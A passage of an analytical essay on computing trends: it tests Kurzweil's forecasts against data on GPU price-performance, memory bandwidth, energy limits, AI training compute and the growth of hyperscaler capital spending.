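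But he made a mistake in the conversion. If a price falls by 41 percent a year, 59 percent of it remains after one year and half of it after 16 months. Tuomi calculated how long something that grows by 41 percent a year takes to double, which is 24 months. The error affects all his halving times:

| Desktop computers | Yearly fall in price | Tuomi's halving time | Correct halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
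| 1976–1989 | 18% | 50 months | 42 months |
| 1989–1994 | 34% | 28 months | 20 months |
| 1994–1999 | 41% | 24 months | 16 months |
| 1995–2000 (a rival estimate) | 17% | 53 months | 45 months |

So one of his own sources showed prices halving faster than every 18 months in the late 1990s. He also cites a fall of 35 percent a year for microprocessors between 1985 and 1996, or a halving every 19 months. These are mostly prices of complete computers. Nordhaus describes an $809 machine from 2005 with a $218 processor, and points out that the other parts were probably not getting cheaper as quickly. Nordhaus's own measure, which counts only computing performance, implies a halving every 14 or 15 months between 1990 and 2002.

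Kurzweil used "exponential" more loosely than Tuomi did. He thought Moore's law was too narrow a target because it covers only the latest of his five methods of computing, while his own law concerns how much computation a dollar buys across all five. KurzweilAI's *Kurzweil debates ‘law of accelerating returns’ with Denton, Tuomi* (2003) announced a debate between them at a conference that year.

Tuomi was right that Moore never gave a figure of 18 months, that transistor counts, speed and price are different quantities, and that none of them had grown at a constant rate. But he went too far when he called Moore's law invalid. By his own figures, Intel's processors went from 2,250 transistors in 1971 to 42 million in 2000, doubling every 24.5 months on average. Doubling every two years would have given 52 million, about a quarter more, which is a small error after 29 years.

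Kurzweil was right about the broad trend in price, which his argument requires. But a trend that is "exponential" in the loose sense doesn't support his predicted dates, because they depend on how quickly the doubling time shrinks.

Tuomi's economic argument has held up better than his arithmetic. He thought the chip industry had kept growing because new markets made up for each shortfall in demand, first calculators, then personal computers, then the internet. He predicted that this would soon end, but AI became another such market, as his explanation would allow.

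### AI chips since 2006

Most AI systems run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that were originally designed to draw images and can perform thousands of operations in parallel. The research group Epoch AI collected prices and speeds for 470 GPUs from 2006 to 2021 and found that FLOP per second per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. A newer Epoch AI estimate, based on the AI chips that companies bought between 2023 and 2025, puts growth at 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* page, last updated in November 2026, still uses this estimate.

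| Chips | Period | Doubling time of performance per dollar | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 470 GPUs | 2006–2021 | 2.46 years | 2.24–2.72 (95%) |
| Best-value GPU of each month | 2006–2021 | 2.95 years | 2.54–3.52 (95%) |
| GPUs common in AI research | 2006–2021 | 2.07 years | 1.54–3.13 (95%) |
| AI chips, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | 1.4–2.3 (90%) |

All of these are slower than the 11 to 14 months of the two decades before 2006. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, date the slowdown later. After accounting for cloud computing and new types of chip, they found that the cost of computation fell at its long-run pace until the mid-2010s and has fallen more slowly since.

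Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, found a doubling time of about 2.6 years. The newest figure does not necessarily show a recovery, because the two estimates measure different things. Rahman's trend compares models of chip, so a chip that hardly anyone bought can count as much as a bestseller. For the newer estimate, Epoch AI divided the combined performance of all the chips sold in a quarter by the total spent on them. The result jumps when buyers switch to a new generation, even if the chips on sale have not changed.

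Performance per dollar grew by 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of chips from the American company Nvidia. The first two quarters lie above the fitted line, the next six below it and the last four above it. Growth that is faster than exponential typically produces this bowl shape, but here a single change of product caused it. Twelve quarters are too few to tell whether the long-run rate has risen.

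### Number formats and dearer chips

Computers can store a number in more or fewer bits (zeros and ones). According to Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Hardware*, formats with more bits are more precise but need more storage and computation, and AI developers have been moving to shorter formats. Neural networks tolerate the resulting rounding errors well.

Whether a new chip counts as faster can depend on the number format used to measure its speed. According to Epoch AI's list of chip speeds, Nvidia's H100 chip (2022) performs 6.7 × 10¹³ operations per second on 32-bit numbers, slightly more than the 6.2 × 10¹³ of its successor, the B200 (2024). On 16-bit numbers, the speed rose from 9.9 × 10¹⁴ to 2.2 × 10¹⁵. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* uses the 32-bit speeds, and notes that real performance in AI may be higher because training usually relies on shorter formats.

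Within one format, progress is steadier. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that the 16-bit speed of chips grew 36 percent a year, with a similar trend at 32 bits. Switching to a shorter format, or to circuits built specially for AI, brings an additional jump. An analyst who follows a chip family from 32-bit to 16-bit to 4-bit speeds includes these jumps in the trend and gets much faster growth. The jumps from shorter formats cannot continue for long, because going from 32 bits to four took three halvings and two more would leave a single bit.

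To avoid this problem, Epoch AI multiplied each chip's speed by the number of bits in the format, so that doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't count as an improvement. A small bias remains because Nvidia's GB300, which accounted for more than half of the spending at the end of 2025, does six times as many operations at four bits as at 16, instead of four times as many. Counting the GB300 by its 16-bit speed would lower the growth rate from 49 to about 41 percent a year.

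Chips have also become more expensive, so speed per dollar has grown more slowly than speed per chip. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation. It is roughly 200 times as fast, so it provides about 37 times as much computation per dollar.

Part of the price of a chip is the seller's profit. Google and Amazon design AI chips for their own data centres and pay only their manufacturing partners, so Epoch AI uses that lower cost for those chips. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e has nearly six times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's H100. If competition forced Nvidia to cut its margins, performance per dollar would rise quickly without any technical progress, but the gain could not be repeated.

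### Kurzweil's forecast and a current chip

One GB300 chip performs 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, and Epoch AI's figures imply a price of about $42,000, so $1,000 buys about 6 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. Kurzweil's forecast of 10¹⁷ is some 1,700 times higher, or nearly 11 doublings. If performance per dollar grows 49 percent a year, it will reach that level in about 2044, with the confidence interval giving a range of 2040 to 2050. To reach it by mid-2032, performance per dollar would have to double about every seven months.

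The result depends on the chip and the format, so the table gives some alternatives, counted from the start of 2026:

| Chip and format | FLOP/s for $1,000 | Shortfall from 10¹⁷ | Date at 49% a year | Date at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit, at $26,000 | 3.8 × 10¹³ | 2,600-fold | 2045 | 2056 |
| GB300, 16-bit | 6.0 × 10¹³ | 1,700-fold | 2044 | 2054 |
| TPU v6e, 16-bit, at Google's cost | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ | 440-fold | 2041 | 2049 |
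| GB300, 4-bit | 3.6 × 10¹⁴ | 280-fold | 2040 | 2047 |

Even the most favourable case is about eight years late. Kurzweil's next threshold, 10²⁶ for $1,000, is a billion times higher. At 49 percent growth a year, reaching it would take another 52 years, which would move the forecast from the mid-2040s to the 2090s.

These dates could shift because Kurzweil's "computations" are not exactly FLOP. His chart includes mechanical calculators that could only add, and his figure for the brain counts signals passing through the connections between neurons. There is no agreed way to convert either into multiplications of two 16-bit numbers. The choice of unit can matter enormously. Nordhaus, for example, converts one FLOP into about 475 units of his own index. An error of a factor of ten in either direction would move the dates by about six years. Adjusting for inflation makes the dates only a little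 over a year earlier, because a 2005 dollar bought about as much as $1.65 did in 2025. The dates may also be too early, because the prices cover only the chip and its card, without the rest of the server or the electricity, and the speeds are theoretical maximums that real programs rarely reach.

The introduction to an essay by Kurzweil (2003), in *Understanding the Accelerating Rate of Change*, mentions his prediction that computers would exceed the human brain's computing power by 2020. Nvidia's best AI chip in 2020, the A100, performed 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 16 bits. About 65 of these chips would match a brain by his estimate of 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. Large computers had therefore passed that level, but a $1,000 computer was still far below it.

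### The limits of transistors and the ways around them

In a very small transistor, electrons pass through barriers that should stop them, an effect called quantum tunnelling. Tuomi cites a physics article from 2000, which calculated that if transistors kept shrinking at the old pace, there would be less than one electron to switch each of them by 2020. Manufacturers avoided this by shrinking transistors more slowly. Their names for each generation of chips hide this slowdown. A "2-nanometre" chip has no important feature that small, and its transistors are about 45 nanometres apart.

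Money may be a tighter limit than physics. A new chip factory cost about $2 billion in 2002 and now costs more than $20 billion, and the research effort behind each doubling has also grown. Moore often predicted that the cost of factories would stop the trend before physical limits did.

Some ways around these limits already work. The most direct is a new transistor shape in which the gate that controls the current surrounds the channel on all sides, reducing leakage. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began mass production of such chips at the end of 2025. Another is to join several pieces of silicon into one chip larger than the printing machines can otherwise make, as Nvidia does in Blackwell. The buyer pays for the extra silicon, so this helps speed per chip more than speed per dollar. The third is to specialise chips for AI. Rahman attributes the recent gains to both higher transistor counts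 and designs made for AI. A chip that performs only a few kinds of operation can devote more of its area to them, though designers gain less each time they remove something.

In his 2001 Edge essay *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil wrote that flat chips would reach their limits in 10 to 15 years and that three-dimensional computing would take over as the sixth method. Flat chips have lasted longer than that. The economist Arnold Kling objected that Kurzweil gives no reason why a new technology should improve at the same rate as the one it replaces. The switch from faster clocks to parallel chips supports Kling's objection, because progress continued but the doubling time for GPUs was about twice as long as for the computers of the 1990s.

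Stacking transistors in layers would also run into the heat problem that stopped clock speeds from rising. Heat leaves a chip through its surface, so ten layers of working transistors produce ten times as much heat per square millimetre as one layer, unless each transistor uses less power.

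## Memory, links between chips and energy

Programs rarely reach a chip's maximum speed, often because data reaches the arithmetic circuits more slowly than they can process it. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), AI training uses perhaps 20 to 70 percent of the maximum.

### How data reach the arithmetic circuits

The connection strengths in a neural network, also called parameters, need far more space than the small, fast stores beside the arithmetic circuits provide, so they sit in the chip's main memory and the chip fetches them as needed. Memory capacity is how much data the main memory holds, bandwidth is how many bytes arrive from it per second, and latency is the delay before the first byte arrives. Engineers spread a model that is too big for one chip over many chips, which exchange intermediate results through links. Google used 6,144 chips to train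 its language model PaLM in 2022.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and in the simplest design it needs all its parameters for each token. The essay *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives the example of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters of one byte each, running on 20 Nvidia H100 chips. Each parameter takes one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes 3.2 trillion operations, which the chips can do in about 0.05 milliseconds. But reading the 1.6 terabytes of parameters from memory at a combined 60 terabytes per second takes 27 milliseconds, so the arithmetic circuits are busy only 0.2 percent of the time.

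The usual remedy is to serve many users at once, so that the chips can use each parameter for everyone before fetching the next. In this example, arithmetic and reading would take equally long with about 500 users. However, each user's text adds its own data to memory, and large groups slow each user's replies. Erdil (2025) modelled this trade-off between cost and speed in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, with separate limits for arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and latency.

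Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) showed this effect in practice in *AI and Memory Wall* by running two language models, BERT-Base and GPT-2, on the same Intel processor. GPT-2 took much longer, although the models are about the same size and need about the same number of operations. GPT-2 writes token by token and has to fetch its parameters again for each token, while BERT processes a whole text at once and so uses each parameter many times per fetch.

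### How fast each part improves

Epoch AI fitted exponential trends to 47 AI chips from 2010 to 2023. Gholami and colleagues did the same for server hardware over 20 years, and the table gives their growth rates as doubling times. The last column compares two recent Nvidia chips, with memory figures from *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a list of specifications from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

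| Quantity | Doubling time, AI chips, 2010–2023 (90% interval) | Doubling time, servers, 20 years | Gain from H100 (2022) to B200 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed | 2.3 years (2.1–2.6) | 1.3 years | 2.2-fold |
| Operations per unit of energy | 3.0 years (2.7–3.3) | – | – |
| Memory capacity | 4 years (3–6) | – | 2.3-fold |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 years (3–5) | 2.9 years | 2.4-fold |
| Speed of links between chips | No fitted trend | 4.1 years | – |

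Gholami and colleagues found faster growth in arithmetic speed than Epoch AI did, probably because their figures include the jump from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's first row covers only 32-bit speeds.

Memory bandwidth and energy efficiency have grown roughly exponentially, but more slowly than arithmetic speed. On Epoch AI's figures, the number of operations a chip can do for each byte it reads doubles about every five years. Over 20 years, Gholami and colleagues found a 60,000-fold gain in arithmetic speed, a 100-fold gain in memory bandwidth and a 30-fold gain in the speed of links between chips. William Wulf and Sally McKee predicted such a gap in 1995, named it the memory wall and pointed out that the difference between diverging exponentials also grows exponentially.

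The newest chips don't fit this pattern. Memory bandwidth grew slightly more than 16-bit arithmetic speed between the H100 and the B200. Two chips are too few to establish a trend, but SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* also put the gain in bandwidth at two to three times per chip generation. Nvidia's recent generations have come about two years apart, so bandwidth now seems to be growing much faster than it did on average from 2010 to 2023.

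The bandwidth of links between chips grows irregularly. PCIe, the standard connection inside a computer, went from 32 gigabytes per second in 2011 to 128 in 2023, doubling every six years. But Nvidia's own NVLink carries 900 gigabytes per second on the H100, seven times as much. Bandwidth jumps whenever a manufacturer introduces a new kind of link, and the measured growth rate depends on which kinds the analyst counts.

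According to SemiAnalysis, latency has not improved from one generation of GPUs to the next. This matters most when a single user wants a very fast reply, because the chip then spends much of its time waiting for data. Better software can hide some of the delay by fetching the next data while the chip is still calculating.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl described how a slow part holds back a whole job. Suppose a fraction p of the running time can be made s times faster, while the rest stays the same. The whole job then gets faster by a factor of

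1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If one part of a job takes nine tenths of the time and becomes ten times faster, the whole job takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of its old time, so it is 5.3 times faster. If that part becomes 100 times faster, the job is 9.2 times faster. However fast that part becomes, the job can't get more than ten times faster, because the remaining tenth still takes as long as before.

Memory bandwidth also improves exponentially, though, so it slows overall growth but does not end it. A job might spend half its time on arithmetic and half on reading memory. If arithmetic speed doubles every 2.3 years and bandwidth every 4.1, then after 20 years the arithmetic is about 415 times faster and the reading 29 times faster. The whole job is 55 times faster and spends 93 percent of its time reading memory. From then on, its speed doubles about every four years, close to the rate for memory bandwidth.

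### The bottleneck argument and the reply

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones apply similar reasoning to whole economies in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They argue that growth may depend less on what people do well than on what is essential but hard to improve. In a version with two inputs, output is

Y = (X₁^ρ + X₂^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, both are essential. With ρ = −1 the formula becomes 1/Y = 1/X₁ + 1/X₂, which has the same form as Amdahl's law. However large X₁ becomes, Y cannot exceed X₂. Spending also shifts towards the input that improves more slowly, since the other one keeps getting cheaper.

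The argument implies that cheap arithmetic is of little use to AI unless memory, links between chips and energy keep up. Kurzweil's case for 2045 is based only on the price of computation, and would fail if another input lagged far enough behind.

But engineers redesign systems to need less of whatever is scarce, which in Amdahl's terms changes p. One well-documented example is memory use during training. A network produces intermediate results between its input and its answer, and the computer normally stores them all because it needs them again to adjust the parameters. Engineers found that it can store only some and recalculate the rest. Gholami and colleagues report that this cuts the memory for these results by up to a factor of five, with only 20 percent more arithmetic. At Epoch AI's growth rates, a fivefold saving offsets about 12 years of memory capacity growing more slowly than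 arithmetic.

Shorter number formats help too. Storing a trained model's parameters in four bits can make the model up to eight times smaller with little loss of accuracy, though going below four bits is harder.

There is now some evidence that chips as a whole are getting better at work limited by memory. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index rates chips for inference, which means running a trained model, on memory and communication as well as arithmetic. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, write that gains in inference can be much larger than arithmetic speed suggests. Li used the index and data on chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Both figures include growth in the number of chips. Per unit of arithmetic,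 capacity to run agents rose by nearly 80 percent.

That evidence strongly supports the reply, but it covers only one year. Redesigns also tend to produce one-time gains. An engineer who has already cut memory use fivefold by recalculating results can't repeat that gain with the same method. Engineers would have to keep finding new methods to offset a steadily widening gap.

### The memory shortage of 2026

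Most computers use a type of memory called DRAM. AI chips use stacks of DRAM known as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sit beside the processor and deliver data much faster.

The price of memory fell for decades, but the exponential trend slowed long before the AI boom. A gigabyte of DRAM cost roughly $1,000 in 2000, $10 to $20 in 2010 and $3 to $4 in 2020. The price therefore halved about every year and a half in the first decade, but only about every five years in the second.

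Memory prices then rose sharply. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* gives figures from the research firm Counterpoint for the third quarter of 2026. DRAM revenue was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, although shipments had grown only about 4 percent. If shipments are counted in bits, the average price per bit rose about 4.5-fold (4.69 divided by 1.04), which is about as large as the fall between 2010 and 2020. Some of the rise may reflect a shift towards more expensive kinds of memory.

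The main cause is demand from AI. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips used over 90 percent of all HBM made in 2025. By its count, the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 has grown 4.1-fold a year (interval 4.0 to 4.5). This growth comes largely from making more chips, so it is consistent with the slower trend per chip.

Spending has shifted as the bottleneck argument predicts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) finds that HBM rose from about half of the component cost of leading AI chips in early 2024 to about two thirds by the end of 2025. The market research firm TrendForce estimates in *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) that memory accounts for 47 percent of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026, and forecasts 68 percent for 2027. It also expects their total capital spending to grow by half in 2027. If both forecasts are right, their capital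 spending on everything else will fall by about 9 percent that year.

The recent history of chip packaging suggests that this could be a passing effect of demand rather than a break in the trend. In late 2024 the scarcest component was the advanced packaging that joins processors to their memory, but that shortage eased during 2025 as the manufacturer TSMC expanded. Memory makers have a similar incentive to build factories, and some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at the Korean manufacturer SK Hynix. An earlier memory boom also passed, with DRAM prices roughly doubling between 2016 and early 2018 and falling back by the end of 2019.

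But forecasters do not expect a quick return to the old prices. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports TrendForce's forecast that ordinary DRAM will rise 10 to 15 percent in the last quarter of 2026 and then by less each quarter, down to 0 to 5 percent in late 2027. Together, these increases would leave prices 19 to 51 percent higher at the end of 2027 than in the third quarter of 2026. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilise around the middle of 2027. The outlook for supply is worse. Han's *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (2026) cites industry sources who said that supply from the leading manufacturers would shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two to three quarters.

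The price jump is probably temporary, because it was caused by demand rather than a physical limit. The slowdown of the 2010s is more worrying for a forecast of exponential growth, because it happened without a comparable shortage. Even if new factories bring prices back down, the price per bit may keep halving only every five years, much more slowly than the price of arithmetic.

### The lowest possible energy per operation

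Arithmetic and data transfer both use energy, nearly all of which ends up as heat. According to Epoch AI, the number of operations chips perform per unit of energy doubles every three years, while their speed doubles every 2.3 years. Because speed has grown faster than energy efficiency, the power each chip draws has tended to rise.

Energy efficiency has a known physical limit. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 draws about 700 watts and performs 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so each operation uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or about 250 million times Landauer's limit for erasing one bit.

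The real room for improvement is smaller, because one operation erases many bits. Ordinary logic circuits discard information at almost every step, and multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes about 1,000 steps. If each operation erases 1,000 bits, the H100 uses about 250,000 times the minimum energy. That leaves room for 18 doublings in efficiency, which would take 54 years at the current rate. Ordinary transistors will probably stop improving well before then, because they need signals much stronger than thermal noise to avoid errors, and charging their wires takes energy.

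This limit leaves room for decades of progress, but with ordinary circuits it rules out Kurzweil's forecast of 10²⁶ computations per second for $1,000 in the mid-2040s. Even if each computation erased only one bit, a machine that fast would draw about 290 kilowatts at room temperature. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost more than the machine within a day and a half. With 1,000 erased bits per computation, it would draw 290 megawatts, as much as a large data centre.

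The known way around the limit is reversible computing, in which circuits keep enough information to run each step backwards and so avoid erasing bits. Kurzweil discusses it in his 2005 book. Engineers have built small test circuits of this kind, but no reversible chip competes with a GPU.

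## The total computing power used to train AI

Training compute, the total number of operations used to train one model, has grown much faster than the amount of computation a dollar buys, because developers have also bought more chips and run them for longer.

### How outsiders estimate training compute

Training compute is the product of four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

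Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. For example, 100,000 H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 40 percent utilisation.

Leading companies rarely publish how much computing power they use to train a model, but outsiders can estimate it with a rule of thumb if they know the model's size and how much text it trained on. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to produce an output and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

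When even these facts are secret, analysts start from a company's electricity or spending. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts the last figure into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, and OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gives a broadly similar number. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind is less precise, at between 1 and 2.5 million, because Epoch AI does not know how Google divides its chips between its AI laboratory and its other businesses. These totals are also a poor guide to how much computing power was used to train any one model. In 2024 most of OpenAI's computing power went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025).

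### The trend since 2010

In May 2010 researchers at the University of Montreal published a vision network that took about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ operations to train, which a single Nvidia H100 chip could do in less than a second. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than a trillion times as many.

As of November 2026, Epoch AI puts growth for frontier language models at five times a year since 2020, a doubling every 5.2 months. Frontier models here are those among the five largest by training compute when they came out. Epoch AI studied the earlier history in 2024, and the growth rate depended on the models and the period:

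| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1-fold | 3.7–4.6 |
| Ten largest at the time | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3-fold | 4.9–5.7 |
| Ten largest at the time | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2-fold | 3.6–4.9 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5-fold | 7.4–12.2 |
| Ten largest language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0-fold | 3.1–7.3 |
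| Five largest language models | Since 2020 | 5-fold | 4–6 |

Growth in the training compute of the largest models slowed around 2018. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early experiments were tiny compared with the hardware available, so researchers could scale them up easily until they needed large dedicated clusters of chips. For language models, growth slowed around 2020, when they caught up with the largest models of other kinds.

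For the ten largest models, two exponentials joined at a break fit better than one (a BIC of 201.5 against 222.4), and a hyperbolic curve fit worst (261.6). So the growth rate fell, whereas Kurzweil's theory predicts that it rises. The break is sensitive to the sample, though. These scores exclude two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, and including them lowers the growth rate after 2018 from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold. Among all notable models, no alternative fit clearly better than a single exponential.

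Epoch AI also checked its trend by projecting forward from GPT-3, which took 3 × 10²³ operations to train in 2020. Growth of four to five times a year gives 4 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁵ operations for December 2023, when Google announced Gemini Ultra, and Epoch AI estimates that model took 5 × 10²⁵. But those growth rates were based partly on models released after GPT-3. In data up to June 2020, training compute grew 3.2-fold a year for all notable models and 6.9-fold a year for the largest, so a forecaster at the time would have expected between 2 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The estimate for Gemini Ultra falls within that range, but the top of the range is 15 times the bottom.

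The trend is least certain for recent models, because Epoch AI has had little data on closed ones since early 2025. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the record for training compute grew about 4.3-fold a year, slightly slower than the headline figure. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, whereas five-fold yearly growth would have meant a factor of 56. Grok 4 was not markedly better than some smaller models, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in Transformer.

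OpenAI could make GPT-5 better with less computing power because it concentrated on post-training, the phase after a model has learned from a large body of text, when it is trained on tasks such as solving problems step by step. Post-training had used about a hundredth of the total computing power, so companies could increase it many times over without adding much to the total. This stops working once post-training makes up a large part of the total, so Epoch AI expected the old trend to resume. It is also unclear which computing to count. These figures cover only the final training run, but if a large model generates the training data for a smaller one, the large model's compute arguably belongs in the smaller one's total. OpenAI's spending on computing for research, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's training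 run was smaller.

### Where the growth comes from

The factors in training compute multiply, so their logarithms add up, and each factor's share of the total growth is its share of the logarithm. Epoch AI measured three of them for the largest models since 2018:

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th–90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 1.50–1.91 | 41% |
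| Length of the run | 1.53-fold | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41-fold | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |

Utilisation rose about 1.1-fold a year, but that estimate rests on only 22 models.

Because faster chips also cost more, dividing the growth between price and spending is more informative. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of the largest runs grows 3.5-fold a year. The current estimate for AI chips is that the computation a dollar buys grows 1.49-fold a year. Together, these rates give 5.2-fold annual growth in computation, close to the measured trend. Cheaper computation then accounts for a quarter of the growth on a logarithmic scale, or just under a fifth with an older estimate of 1.35-fold. Nearly all the rest comes from higher spending, which includes the cost of longer runs, since using chips for twice as long costs about twice as much.

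Spending on training compute cannot outgrow the economy forever, but computation can keep getting cheaper for as long as engineers find improvements. At five-fold yearly growth, training compute rises tenfold in 17 months. If spending levelled off and only the amount of computation per dollar grew, at 49 percent a year, the same increase would take almost six years.

The useful length of a training run is also limited. For a developer who wants the best possible model by a fixed date, starting earlier allows a longer run but means committing to older chips and methods. If hardware and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, the effective compute of a run of length L is proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, so g = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4 and the best length is about 8.6 months. Runs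 have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and would reach that limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Training compute would then grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of five-fold, unless developers added chips faster to compensate.

### The largest run and the supply of chips

The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly six-fold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

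If the largest training run grows five-fold a year and chip sales grow 2.5-fold, the run's share of new chips' computing capacity doubles every year. That cannot continue indefinitely, but the share is still small. Training Grok 4 took as much computation as 40,000 H100s perform in a year at 40 percent utilisation. Epoch AI estimates that the world had the equivalent of about 16 million H100s in operation at the end of 2025, so Grok 4 used roughly a quarter of one percent of their yearly capacity. If that share doubled every year, a single run would require all the world's AI chips in a little under nine years.

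A practical limit would come sooner, because no developer controls all the chips. OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and much of that went to experiments and to answering users. If a developer with 15 percent of the chips devoted a third of the chips' time to one training run, that run would use 5 percent of the world's capacity. A share that doubled every year, starting from Grok 4's share, would reach 5 percent in just over four years.

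Part of the doubling also comes from longer runs, which use the same chips for more of the year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts growth in the computing power in use during a run at only about 2.4-fold a year, about as fast as the world's stock of Nvidia chips grows. Dividing the five-fold trend by the 1.4-fold growth in run length gives a higher rate of 3.6-fold a year. At 2.4-fold, a run's share of the chips hardly changes, while at 3.6-fold it doubles about every two years.

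The leading developers' computing power has been growing faster than the industry's. OpenAI's increased about fourfold a year up to the end of 2025, while the world's tripled in 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, the top two developers start with 20 percent of the world's AI computing power, and their share grows by a third each year. They would have 80 percent within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry, so maintaining fourfold growth would require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending every year.

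### Capital spending against the size of the economy

Most of the money comes from hyperscalers, a few companies that run very large data centres: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts their capital spending at $241 billion in 2024, $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026, a rise of 87 percent from 2025 to 2026. Epoch AI found that this spending grew by an average of about 70 percent a year over the three years to early 2026.

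The table extends both rates and compares the results with US output, assuming output of $32 trillion in 2026 and growth of 5 percent a year before adjusting for inflation. The last column gives financial analysts' forecasts.

| Year | Spending at 87% growth (share of US output) | Spending at 70% growth (share of US output) | Analysts' consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | $2.7 trillion (8%) | $2.2 trillion (6%) | $1.2 trillion |
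| 2030 | $9.5 trillion (24%) | $6.5 trillion (17%) | $1.2 trillion |
| 2032 | $33 trillion (77%) | $19 trillion (44%) | – |
| 2033 | $62 trillion (137%) | $32 trillion (71%) | – |
| 2034 | $115 trillion (243%) | $54 trillion (115%) | – |

Spending would overtake US economic output in 2033 at the faster rate and in 2034 at the slower one. The comparison is rough, since these companies also build abroad and spend some of the money on things other than AI. But even if the economy were twice as large, the date would move back by little more than a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts American investment in data centres, their hardware and networking at 1.4 percent of US output in early 2026, up from 0.7 percent before the AI boom.

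The analysts expect spending to reach $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stay almost flat until 2030. If they are right, the computing power sold each year would then grow only as fast as price-performance, about 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. However, their recent forecasts have been much too low. The Next Web (2026) reports that the consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

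### Finance

The hyperscalers used to pay for their data centres with cash from their operations, but that cash has grown only 23 percent a year. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that capital spending would overtake it around the third quarter. Oracle had already passed that point, while Microsoft would not reach it until 2028 on current trends. Amazon's cash from operations rose 30 percent in a year, but its free cash flow, which is what remains after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion.

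Companies in this position have to use up savings, borrow or sell shares. FactSet (2026) describes a shift towards debt, new shares and large leases, and The Decoder reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares. All five companies remain profitable, so outside investors can keep the growth going for a while, but can also stop it quickly if they lose confidence in the returns.

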